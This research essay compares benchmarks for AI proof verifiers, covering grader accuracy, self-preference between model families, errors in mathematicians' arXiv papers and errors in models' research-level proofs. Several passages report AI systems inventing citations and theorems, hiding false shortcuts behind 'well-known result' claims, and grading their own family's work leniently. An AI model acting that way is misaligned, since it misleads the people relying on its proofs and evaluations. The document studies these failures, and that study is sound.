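*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school olympiads. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,615 of the proofs and its o3 wrote 892, together almost half the total. Qwen3-235B wrote 890, Gemini 2.5 Pro 878, Grok-3-mini 461 and DeepSeek-R1 326. About 43% of the proofs are correct.

Thirteen people graded the proofs as right or wrong and gave written reasons. All had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They didn't know which model had written each proof, and they had the official solution when there was one. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini, without a verdict. The researchers found no significant change in how often the graders agreed with o4-mini afterwards.

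Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, then

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. Some errors are probably subtle enough to escape both graders, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of the proofs to train a small open model, R1-Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human one. The resulting verifier, OPC-R1-8B, was right on 83.8% of 292 held-out proofs, compared with 70.7% for the base model. With a majority vote over five attempts, it reached 88.1%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The held-out problems were not used in training, but the generators, type of competition and graders were the same. The researchers warn that this may inflate the score.

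The Open Proof Corpus also reports a test of OPC-R1-8B on 560 proofs of undergraduate problems from the Putnam competition. Its training data excluded almost all problems at that level. It scored 75.0% and the base model 72.1%, so the gain from training shrank from 13.1 points to 2.9, which is within the margin of error. These proofs appear to come from the same generators as the rest of the corpus, so changing only the problems may be enough to remove most of the benefit.

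### OPC-R1-8B on ProofVerifier's test

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained their own verifier from the same base model and compared all three on two tests.

| Verifier | OPC test | ProofVerifier test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Training on the OPC raised OPC-R1-8B's score by 11 points on the OPC test and lowered it by 7 on the other test. ProofVerifier-8B gained about 5 points on both. It was trained on 20,904 examples, twelve times as many as OPC-R1-8B, but still scored 6 points lower on the OPC test, so more data from varied sources didn't fully replace a small amount from the OPC.

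Part of OPC-R1-8B's fall of 17 points may come from the mix of right and wrong proofs. Only 37% of the proofs in the OPC test are right, against 59% in ProofVerifier's, so a verifier that rejects too many proofs would do better on the OPC. In the most extreme case, a verifier could score 82.0% on the OPC by rejecting every wrong proof and accepting only 51% of the right ones. At the same rates, it would score 0.59 × 51 + 0.41 × 100, or about 71%, on ProofVerifier's test. That would still leave 6 points of the fall unexplained, and a less extreme verifier would leave more. But the ProofVerifier test has only 238 proofs of 51 problems, so its scores have a margin of error of at least 6 points.

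The ProofVerifier test also favours ProofVerifier, because Yang and colleagues took it from the same problem sources, prompts and generators as their training data. A third test, ProofBench, would be fairer, but the published comparison on its 435 expert-graded competition proofs leaves out OPC-R1-8B. ProofVerifier-8B scored 67.5% on ProofBench and the base model scored 59.3%.

The generators are also not completely unfamiliar to either verifier. Both projects used DeepSeek-R1 to write proofs, along with models from OpenAI and Google. The way the models were prompted may be a bigger difference, since every proof in the OPC is a model's attempt to solve the problem from scratch, whereas many of ProofVerifier's are human solutions that a model reworked.

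### How ProofVerifier varies its proofs

Yang and colleagues took problems from OlympiadBench, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam, leaving out geometry. Their four generators were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They prompted these models in several ways, which tended to produce different errors:

- **Proving from scratch** often led to invented theorems, or to a proof of only one direction of an "if and only if" statement.
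- **Rephrasing a reference solution** usually gave a correct proof, with an occasional slip buried in a long argument.
- **Filling in masked steps** of a reference solution often gave a proof that skipped a condition or took one for granted.

In the masked proofs, a person wrote most of the text, but the error is sampled from a model that was trying to complete the argument correctly. One problem asks for a proof that certain lengths inside a polygon are rational. The reference solution first shows why considering four-sided polygons is enough, but the model considered only that case without giving the reason. Students also make this mistake, and Yang and colleagues consider the masked errors closer to human ones, though they don't compare them with a collection of human errors.

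To label the proofs, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 judge each one three times and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each. They kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of source, prompt and generator, and the researchers discarded a whole combination if too many labels were wrong. The final round required 90% agreement. Of 30 combinations, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

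Requiring unanimous verdicts, like discarding disputed solutions in ProcessBench, probably removes many of the subtlest errors from the data. A proof with an error that all three models overlook can still enter the training data labelled "correct". The three models also generated proofs, so any leniency towards their own work could affect the labels.

The human checks also removed some of the intended variety. Five of Gemini's six combinations failed them, leaving only 977 rephrased Putnam solutions from Gemini. The training data therefore contain no proofs that Gemini wrote from scratch.

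### Removing one kind of variety at a time

Yang and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter verifier without each kind of variety and measured its accuracy on their own test.

| Variety removed | Accuracy | Fall in points | Training data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | – | 100% |
| Prompting methods | 69.9% | 6.9 | 32.2% |
| Problem sources | 72.9% | 3.9 | 44.0% |
| Generators | 74.1% | 2.7 | 38.7% |

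The number of training steps stayed the same, but each change also removed more than half the data, which could lower accuracy by itself. Something besides the amount of data also mattered, because removing generators left less data than removing problem sources but lowered accuracy less. Training on a random third of the full dataset would have shown how much the amount of data matters.

The evidence for varied prompts is the strongest of the three. Without them, the verifier scored slightly below the base model's 71.6%, much as OPC-R1-8B had after being trained only on proofs written from scratch. The evidence for varied generators is the weakest, because a difference of 2.7 points is only six or seven of the 238 proofs.

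The test set varies in the same ways as the full training data, so these results show the benefit of training on the mixture used in the test. To measure transfer to an unfamiliar generator, one would train on three of the generators and test on the fourth, with the problems and prompts held constant.

### Twenty-two wrong proofs by students

ProofVerifier's training data include human work, but very little of it is wrong. There are 3,688 reference solutions, all labelled right, and 77 proofs by students in an olympiad class, of which 22 are wrong. Two coaches marked the students' work, and a proof counted as right only if both gave it full marks. DeepSeek-V3.1 then reworded or translated the student proofs, which added 244 altered copies of the wrong ones. The copies give the verifier more examples of the same mistakes but presumably few new human errors.

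The 22 originals make up 0.3% of the roughly 7,000 wrong proofs in the training data. The verifier could also learn a shortcut from the human proofs, like the one in RewardBench, because 99.4% of the unaltered ones are right. The many correct proofs written by models make human style a weaker cue, but a verifier could still learn to mark a proof correct because it reads like a textbook.

Yang and colleagues tested changes of style by having Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs to resemble mathematics forum posts, textbook proofs and research articles, while keeping the logical structure. ProofVerifier-8B scored 58.2%, 68.5% and 67.5% on the three versions, 1.5 to 3.3 points above the base model. Its lead over the base model was smaller than on the original proofs, and its accuracy on the forum versions was 18.6 points lower than on the originals, though Yang and colleagues describe the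 verifier as robust to changes of style.

The rewriting may have caused some of this drop. Forum proofs leave more to the reader, so shortening a valid proof could create a real gap in a proof still labeled "correct". The tests also use variants of the same proofs, so they can reveal sensitivity to wording but not whether the verifier catches the errors that people make on a real forum.

### Python checks that worked on another model's answers

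Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, found that a different kind of verifier transferred better. They had a language model write a few short Python functions, each testing one property of an answer, and repeatedly revise them using examples they had misclassified. They developed the functions on GPT-4.1's answers and applied them unchanged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

One test used problems from the AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers. Five models each produced a set of functions. Revision raised the usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 24.3 points on GPT-4.1's answers. Most of the improvement carried over to Gemini's answers, where the average gain was 21.9 points.

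Individual results differed widely from the average. The functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.1 on GPT-4.1's answers and 53.3 on Gemini's, while those by Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 51.5 and 91.6. On a test of whether models call software functions correctly, GPT-5.4's set improved by 55.0 points on GPT-4.1's outputs and not at all on Gemini's.

These results are evidence that a verifier developed on one generator's solutions can work on another's. They are weaker evidence about proofs, because the AIME labels depend only on the final answer. A program can check an answer by substituting it into an equation, regardless of who wrote the solution, but a proof verifier has to follow the argument, so the author's habits could affect its judgment more.

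### Do models favour their own family?

Familiarity can also make a verifier too lenient. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when those models came from other families. In the OPC, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate when judging their own proofs, though Qwen3-235B was not. The lower accuracy could be due to favouritism or to those proofs being harder to judge.

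In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured whether models favoured some developers' solutions when marking. Eleven models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USAMO four times each, and people marked each solution out of 7. Three models then marked the same solutions, using a marking scheme and a correct solution. The researchers subtracted the human mark from the model's mark, then compared the differences for OpenAI's solutions with those for the other solutions. They report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points. Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, gave them 3.7% fewer.

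Their appendix bases this percentage on how large a difference chance could produce, and not on the observed difference, so the average marks are easier to interpret. Out of 42 points, the model graders exceeded the human marks by these amounts:

| Grader | OpenAI's solutions | Other solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.3 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

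Claude is not an OpenAI model, but it favoured OpenAI's solutions by almost as many points as o4-mini did. The difference is smaller relative to Claude's marks, which were much higher overall. Petrov and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions, whereas some other models' solutions were chaotic. Much of o4-mini's apparent bias towards OpenAI could therefore be a preference for clear writing that Claude shares.

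Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, found much less favouritism on university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and seven models marked them on a scale from 0 to 1, which experts had also used. The researchers fitted a regression of the form

model's mark = *b* × human mark + grader's strictness + proof effect + family effect

where the proof effect captures anything about a proof that makes all the graders mark it higher or lower than its human mark would suggest. The family effect applies only when the grader and the generator come from the same family.

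| Family | Extra marks for own family | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| GPT | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | −0.014 | 0.009 |

Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible. Gemini's effect is small compared with that of the most lenient grader, Llama 4 Maverick, whose marks averaged 0.106 above the experts'. But it is about as large as the overall leniency of 0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best-calibrated grader. On the same scale, o4-mini's 5.7-point difference on the USAMO would be 0.14.

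The regression and the USAMO analysis treat clear writing differently. If every model overrates a clearly written proof, the regression's proof effect accounts for this, and the family effect measures only the extra credit a grader gives its own family. The USAMO analysis has no proof effect, so any credit for clarity that human graders don't give counts as favouritism. Subtracting Claude's difference from o4-mini's crudely corrects for this and leaves 0.9 points out of 42, or about 0.02. That is similar to the effects in QEDBench, but a comparison of two graders on six problems is very imprecise.

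The proofs also differ in quality. People gave most of the USAMO solutions very low marks, so a grader had plenty of room to overrate them. QEDBench left less room, because experts passed 67.7% of all the proofs and 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, and a grader can hardly overrate a proof that deserves full marks. If Gemini favoured only the 13.6% of its own proofs that failed, an average effect of 0.033 would mean about 0.24 extra on each of them. The regression can't rule this out, since it assumes the same family effect for good and bad proofs. A separate estimate for wrong proofs would be more useful, because a verifier that accepts them is unsafe to rely on.

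Another possible explanation is that a model tends to be unsure about the same problems when solving and judging them, so it would accept wrong answers to those problems from anyone, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing a model's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of equally capable models. On the MATH500 problems, the correction removed an average of 98.76% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

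Outside mathematics, the effect can be large. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than models from other families placed them. For a model's own answers alone, the difference was 1.22. Because the family average includes a model's own answers, it can't show whether models also favour other models in their family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no model scores its own outputs, so any favouritism found within a family must extend to other models.

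## ArxivMathGradingBench and MathErrataBench: errors in mathematicians' own papers

Mathematicians often post their papers on arXiv, a public archive, before a journal has accepted them. If they later find a mistake, they can upload a corrected version with a comment explaining the change, and the old version stays online. Each correction therefore supplies a labeled error made by a working mathematician, rather than one inserted deliberately or sampled from a model. Two benchmarks released in 2026, ArxivMathGradingBench and MathErrataBench, collect such errors.

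### From revision comments to labelled errors

To build ArxivMathGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues searched revision comments for words such as "mistake" or "flaw" alongside "lemma", "theorem" or "proposition". They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to discard comments that described only typos, formatting or better exposition, then checked entries by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. An appendix describes only 35 papers, apparently an earlier version of the set. A verifier receives the uncorrected PDF and lists where it finds errors.

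Some of these errors matter much more than others. One mathematician wrote that a lemma's proof in their own paper on real algebraic surfaces had ignored one of the two equations defining a set, and that it was no longer clear whether the main result was true. A reader of a paper on dynamical systems pointed out a miscalculation in a lemma, but correcting it left the main results unchanged.

The labels mark where an error is but don't describe it. GPT-5.4 mini checks whether a verifier's answer matches a label, and it gives credit for naming the labelled result or any step in its proof. A verifier that flags a sound step in that proof therefore also gets credit, so the measured recall may be somewhat too high.

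### The same verifiers on competition solutions and on papers

Barkallah and colleagues tested two verifiers, both built on GPT-5.4 mini. The direct verifier reads the whole text and reports errors. The modular verifier first rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It checks each module separately, then returns to the original text to determine which of its objections hold there. The researchers ran each verifier eight times and counted an error as caught if any run flagged it.

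Both verifiers missed around 10% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify's model-written solutions. On the arXiv papers, both missed roughly 40% of the labelled errors, though the modular verifier missed fewer than the other. Mathematicians' errors might be harder for a model to catch than other models' errors, but the two tests differ in many ways besides who wrote the text.

Recall on Hard2Verify is the share of wrong steps that a verifier catches. A step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong, so the benchmark's 158 wrong solutions have nearly five wrong steps each on average. Suppose one solution has nine wrong steps and another has one. A verifier that catches only the nine has a recall of 90%, though it found an error in only half of the solutions. The arXiv papers have about one labelled error each, so a verifier that misses one has usually found no labelled error in that paper.

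Pooling eight runs also helps more when the verifier has to judge every step. A verifier that flagged a random 10% of the steps in each run would flag 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of them at least once. The 90% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the false alarms matter too.

False alarms on the arXiv papers are hard to compare with those on Hard2Verify, because Hard2Verify's annotators judged every step, while the arXiv labels include only errors that the authors disclosed. If a paper has four real errors and its author disclosed one, a verifier that reports exactly those four has a measured precision of 25%. On the arXiv papers, both verifiers listed several errors per paper that matched no label, and some of these are probably real. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of published AI papers, experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes flagged by a checker built on GPT-5. That checker looked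 only for objective errors such as wrong calculations, so experts may confirm a smaller share of objections to a proof.

### Length and earlier checking

Papers are also much longer than competition solutions. The two verifiers had similar recall on Hard2Verify, but the modular one, which checks a short passage at a time, did clearly better on papers. This suggests that length is part of what makes papers hard to check. But splitting up the text may also help because it forces the verifier to state what each part of the argument assumes.

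The errors in the two benchmarks also come from different stages of work. Each solution in Hard2Verify is a model's single attempt, whereas an author has usually reread and revised a paper before posting it, and colleagues may have read it too. This presumably removes most of the easy mistakes. The selection of convincing wrong answers for PRM800K was similar, except that a PRM did the filtering instead of the author.

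AI-written proofs can also contain errors that survive several rounds of checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven preprints in which OpenAI reported progress on central problems. An AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. These cases illustrate OSVerify's successes, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

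The arXiv labels also have the opposite bias, because somebody has to notice an error before the author can correct it. The errors that nobody has noticed may be the hardest to detect. Refereeing doesn't reliably remove them. *FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and still recommended acceptance. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated checker over more than 37,000 mathematics papers, and it flagged errors even in seven works by Euler. Some of its flags may be false alarms, so they are only weak evidence of how many errors remain.

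Finally, the corrected papers are public, so a verifier may have been trained on them. This would raise its recall on human errors and make those errors look easier to detect than they are.

### Model-written proofs at research level

FirstProofGradingBench, another benchmark by Barkallah and colleagues, partly controls for difficulty. Its proofs come from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. The systems produced 39 proofs. Thirty specialists refereed them without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two specialists read each proof.

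Barkallah and colleagues left out one system, whose proofs each had many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with a quoted passage and the reason it is wrong. A verifier gets credit for finding an error only if it gives both the right location and the right reason.

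| | Hard2Verify | ArxivMathGradingBench | FirstProofGradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Models | Mathematicians | Models |
| Level | Competition | Research | Research |
| Labelled errors | 780 wrong steps | 109 | 24 |
| Verifier | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 with web search |
| Runs | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Recall, direct | about 90% | roughly 60% | 54% |
| Recall, modular | about 90% | roughly 60% | 66% |

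More runs raised the modular verifier's recall on the First Proof errors to 71% but barely changed the direct verifier's. With only 24 errors, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way.

Language models wrote all of these proofs, yet a stronger verifier with access to the literature still missed between a third and a half of the errors in a single run. The move from competition problems to research could therefore explain the whole fall in recall from 90% to 60%. GPT-5.5 would probably catch more than 60% of the errors in the arXiv papers. If so, the models' research-level errors might even be harder to catch than the mathematicians'. But the stricter matching rule lowers recall on the First Proof errors, and the arXiv set has its own peculiarities, so the table doesn't show whose errors are harder to catch.

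Precision is easier to interpret here because the referees looked for every error. It was 77% for the modular verifier and 76% for the direct one, so about a quarter of the reported errors matched none that the referees had found. A few of these may still be real errors that the referees overlooked.

### What goes wrong in models' research proofs

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI systems often worked carefully through the routine parts of an argument and passed quickly over the hardest step. Sometimes they justified the key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain it. The referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 proofs.

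In a submission on metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper has no such theorem. Another system invented a definition and cited a paper that predates the concept. Human authors are unlikely to make either mistake honestly.

Other errors look more familiar. In a submission on random differential equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's argument required a property to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only at almost every point. (A property that holds almost everywhere can still fail on a small set. Almost every real number is irrational, for example, but the rationals are not.) A mathematician in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot it.

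These systems are no longer the best available. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) covers the third batch of First Proof problems, from October 2026. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics, passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, with minor, easily corrected errors allowed. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so the results don't measure the improvement exactly. But newer systems may well produce a different mix of errors from that in FirstProofGradingBench.

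### MathErrataBench: 717 issues in 200 preprints

MathErrataBench, from November 2026, covers fewer areas of mathematics in more detail. Most of its 200 preprints are in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers. It contains 717 issues, an average of 3.6 per paper, and its builders identified most of them from corrections in later versions. An issue can be a false or unsupported claim, a faulty definition, or a bad step in a proof or algorithm. Typos and routine omitted algebra don't count. Eleven models read the source text of each preprint and reported issues, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided which of the 717 issues each model had found.

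| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Theorem that claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Text that claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Other false assertion | 35 | 32% |

The third and fourth rows together contain 224 overclaims, nearly a third of the total. In one of them, the authors state that the error in a numerical method shrinks in proportion to h⁴, but expanding the formula gives only h³, so halving h divides the error by about 8 instead of 16. In an example of a faulty algorithm, one paper's authors use a random process to simulate amplitudes that can't be negative, but the process starts at zero and has a 50% chance of being negative at any later time.

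Benchmarks made of solutions to set problems can contain few overclaims like these. The problem fixes the statement to prove, so a solver can fail to prove it but can't claim a stronger theorem than the proof supports. The solutions also have little surrounding text in which to exaggerate. A verifier's score on Hard2Verify is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects overclaims, which make up 31% of MathErrataBench. Overclaims are scarce in these solutions because of the form of writing rather than the author, since a model that writes a whole paper can overclaim too.

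MathErrataBench rates each issue by how much repair it needs. A minor issue needs only a short, routine fix, and a moderate one needs a new but contained argument or a limited weakening of the claim. A serious issue needs an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the claim, or has no known repair. On average, the eleven models found about 71% of the 47 serious issues and 43% of the others. Of the 72 issues that no model found, 57 were minor, 14 moderate and 1 serious.

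The next table covers eight of the eleven models. The last column gives the share of papers in which the model found every labelled issue.

| Model | All issues | Serious issues | Formal results | Prose claims | Algorithms | Papers fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 78.6% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 60.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% | 17.5% |
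| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 61.3% | 45.0% | 29.3% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 58.4% | 36.6% | 44.0% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 57.1% | 42.0% | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 55.0% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 26.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 27.9% | 7.6% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is hard to judge because the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms. Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. It found 555 of the 717 labelled issues with roughly 3,000 reports, so about 12 reports per paper matched none of them. Many of these may be real issues that the authors never corrected, but a referee would have to check them all. A model that reports only two issues per paper can find at most 400 of the labelled issues, or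 56%. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the other models used their maximum.

Astra found 77.4% of the issues but gave the exact severity, type and location for only 42.0% of all issues. It reviewed 12% of the papers perfectly by this standard.

MathErrataBench has no model-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether mathematicians' errors are harder to find than models' errors. Recall did depend on the kind of error. The average model found 53% of broken proof steps and 35% of overclaims in the text, although both came from the same group of authors. If models and mathematicians make these errors in different proportions, a verifier's overall recall will differ between them even if it finds each kind of error equally often in both groups' work.

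### Misunderstandings that professionals would be unlikely to have

IMProofBench provides some evidence that the proportions differ. It consists of 77 research-level problems from 44 mathematicians. Models can search the web and use mathematical software, and the author of each problem grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The grader gives each answer a score and records whether it contains faulty logic, invented facts, miscalculations or conceptual errors.

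Faulty logic was the most common type of error, appearing in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, while each of the other types stayed below 20%. Fundamental misunderstandings appeared in 10% of solutions, and Schmitt and colleagues think some of them are unlikely in any professional working in the area. If they are right, a benchmark made only of professionals' errors would contain few of these misunderstandings, just as a benchmark of solutions to set problems contains few overclaims.

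The 10% figure is rather uncertain. When several people graded the same answers to 18 of the questions, pairs of graders agreed 74% of the time on whether there was a conceptual error. Two graders who each flagged a random 10% of the answers would agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Either conceptual errors were more common in the regraded answers, or the graders agreed little more often than they would by chance. Schmitt and colleagues also didn't have anyone grade professionals' failed attempts on the same form, so the claim about professionals rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

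The models' mistakes were often well hidden. A typical flawed solution contained one false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier and was confidently presented as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently. A verifier built on a similar model might accept it too, whereas a human referee who knows the area would be more likely to ask for a source.

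### How much of the human writing is human?

The assumption that arXiv papers are written by humans is becoming less safe. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some authors presumably use AI without saying so.

AI probably wrote few of the errors in these two benchmarks. ArxivMathGradingBench draws on papers from 2023 to 2025, and the MathErrataBench examples described above date from 2024 and 2025. Liang et al. (2025) estimated AI use from word frequencies, with papers from before ChatGPT as a baseline. In mathematics, estimated use rose by at most about 9% between 2020 and 2024, according to Scimex's summary of the research, *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* Word frequencies can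 reveal AI wording, but an author who had a model polish the English may still have made all the mathematical mistakes. A version built from papers of late 2026 would need to record how the authors had used AI.

### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

To measure the effect of authorship, an experimenter would test the same verifier on errors by mathematicians and errors by models, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The verifier would use the same prompt and number of runs for both, and it must not have seen the corrected versions.

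| | Models' errors (Hard2Verify) | Mathematicians' errors (ArxivMathGradingBench) | Matched experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Research | The same theorems |
| Length | About 2,000 tokens | A whole paper | Similar for both |
| Earlier checking | A single attempt | The author's own revisions | The same stage of revision |
| Labels | Every step judged | Errors the authors disclosed | Every error, from referees who don't know the author |
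| Unit counted | Wrong steps | Separate errors | Separate errors, with reasons |

First Proof already has a human solution of at most eight pages for each of its ten problems, as well as the AI-written ones. An expert refereed the human solutions before the test, and some contributors revised theirs in response. The unrevised drafts and the referees' comments would supply human errors in proofs of the same theorems. These errors would be very few, though, because the contributors believed they had already solved the problems.

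The arXiv method could be extended to papers whose authors credit AI with a substantial part of the research, as some now do. A benchmark builder could collect corrections to those papers and compare them with corrections to papers written without AI, matched by field, length and date. Both groups of authors would have checked their work before posting it and disclosed the errors in the same way. However, authors might check AI-written arguments more or less carefully than their own, and few papers would be entirely the work of a model. To get better labels, the builder could ask the authors about each error, as the builders of SPOT did. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, which contains 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction notice or a retraction, taken from 83 published papers.

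If recall is around 60%, about 100 errors from each kind of author would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in recall. A 10-point difference would require about 400 from each. ArxivMathGradingBench's 109 human errors would be enough for the smaller experiment, but FirstProofGradingBench has only 24 errors by language models.

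## Checking a solution against a reference that uses another method

Annotators may read a reference solution before they label a benchmark's solutions, as they did for ProcessBench and VtG, or a grader may read one alongside each solution it marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a "Full" setting, where the grader sees a reference and a marking scheme, with a "Blind" setting, where it sees only the problem and the solution.

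A grader with a reference can look for its intermediate results in a solution instead of checking every step. But when the solution departs from the reference, the grader has to work out whether the departure is an error or another valid method. Suppose the reference proves by induction that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². It checks the case *n* = 1, then shows that adding the next odd number to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². A solver might instead write the sum forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the *n* columns adds up to 2*n*, so twice the sum is 2*n*² and the sum is *n*². This proof is complete, but a grader who ticks off the parts of the reference will find no base case or inductive step in it.

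Some grading prompts are meant to stop graders from rejecting a proof because it differs from the reference. One prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) treats the reference "as an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a proof like the reference is good enough, but other proofs may be too.

A reference can help a grader find errors, but it can also lead the grader to reject valid solutions that use other methods. If the reference contains a mistake, the grader may repeat it. These effects can occur together, and a single accuracy figure may hide all three.

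### What a preference for one method costs

Take an invented grader that accepts 95% of valid proofs by the reference's method and 60% of valid proofs by other methods. Two models each write 100 proofs, all valid. Model A uses the reference's method in 70 of them and model B in 30. Their scores are

A: 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 60 = 84.5%

B: 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 60 = 70.5%

The gap of 14 points is the difference in how often the two models use the reference's method (40 points) multiplied by the difference in acceptance rates (0.35). Both models are always right, so the gap doesn't reflect correctness. Model A would stay ahead even if only 84% of its proofs were valid. With the same mix of methods among the valid proofs, and a grader that rejected all the invalid ones, it would score 0.84 × 84.5, or 71.0%.

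If there are only two methods and the benchmark's builder switches to a reference that uses the other one, the scores for the two methods swap. Marking the same proofs twice, each time against a different correct reference, would reveal this bias without requiring new proofs.

How much the choice of reference affects scores depends on how often solvers use a different method from the reference. About 27% of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs of Euclid's propositions used a truly different method from the human text. If all its proofs were valid, the hypothetical grader would accept 85.6% of them with the human text as the reference, about 9 percentage points fewer than if they had all used the human text's method. A score can therefore depend on who wrote the reference as well as who wrote the solutions.

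### Finding errors with a reference

Srivatsa and colleagues also ran their first-error test on the model-written solutions in VtG and PRM800K with two kinds of reference, the dataset's own and a version of it rewritten to follow the solver's method. The model being tested wrote the second kind before the test, using the problem, the dataset's reference and the flawed solution. It was told to change only the incorrect parts of the solution.

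| Model | VtG, none | VtG, dataset's | VtG, rewritten | PRM800K, none | PRM800K, dataset's | PRM800K, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
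| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

On PRM800K, Llama 3.1 405B scored 15 points higher when given the dataset's reference solution, and another 8 points higher when given the rewritten one. Even with the rewritten solution, which was correct, it missed more than half of the first errors.

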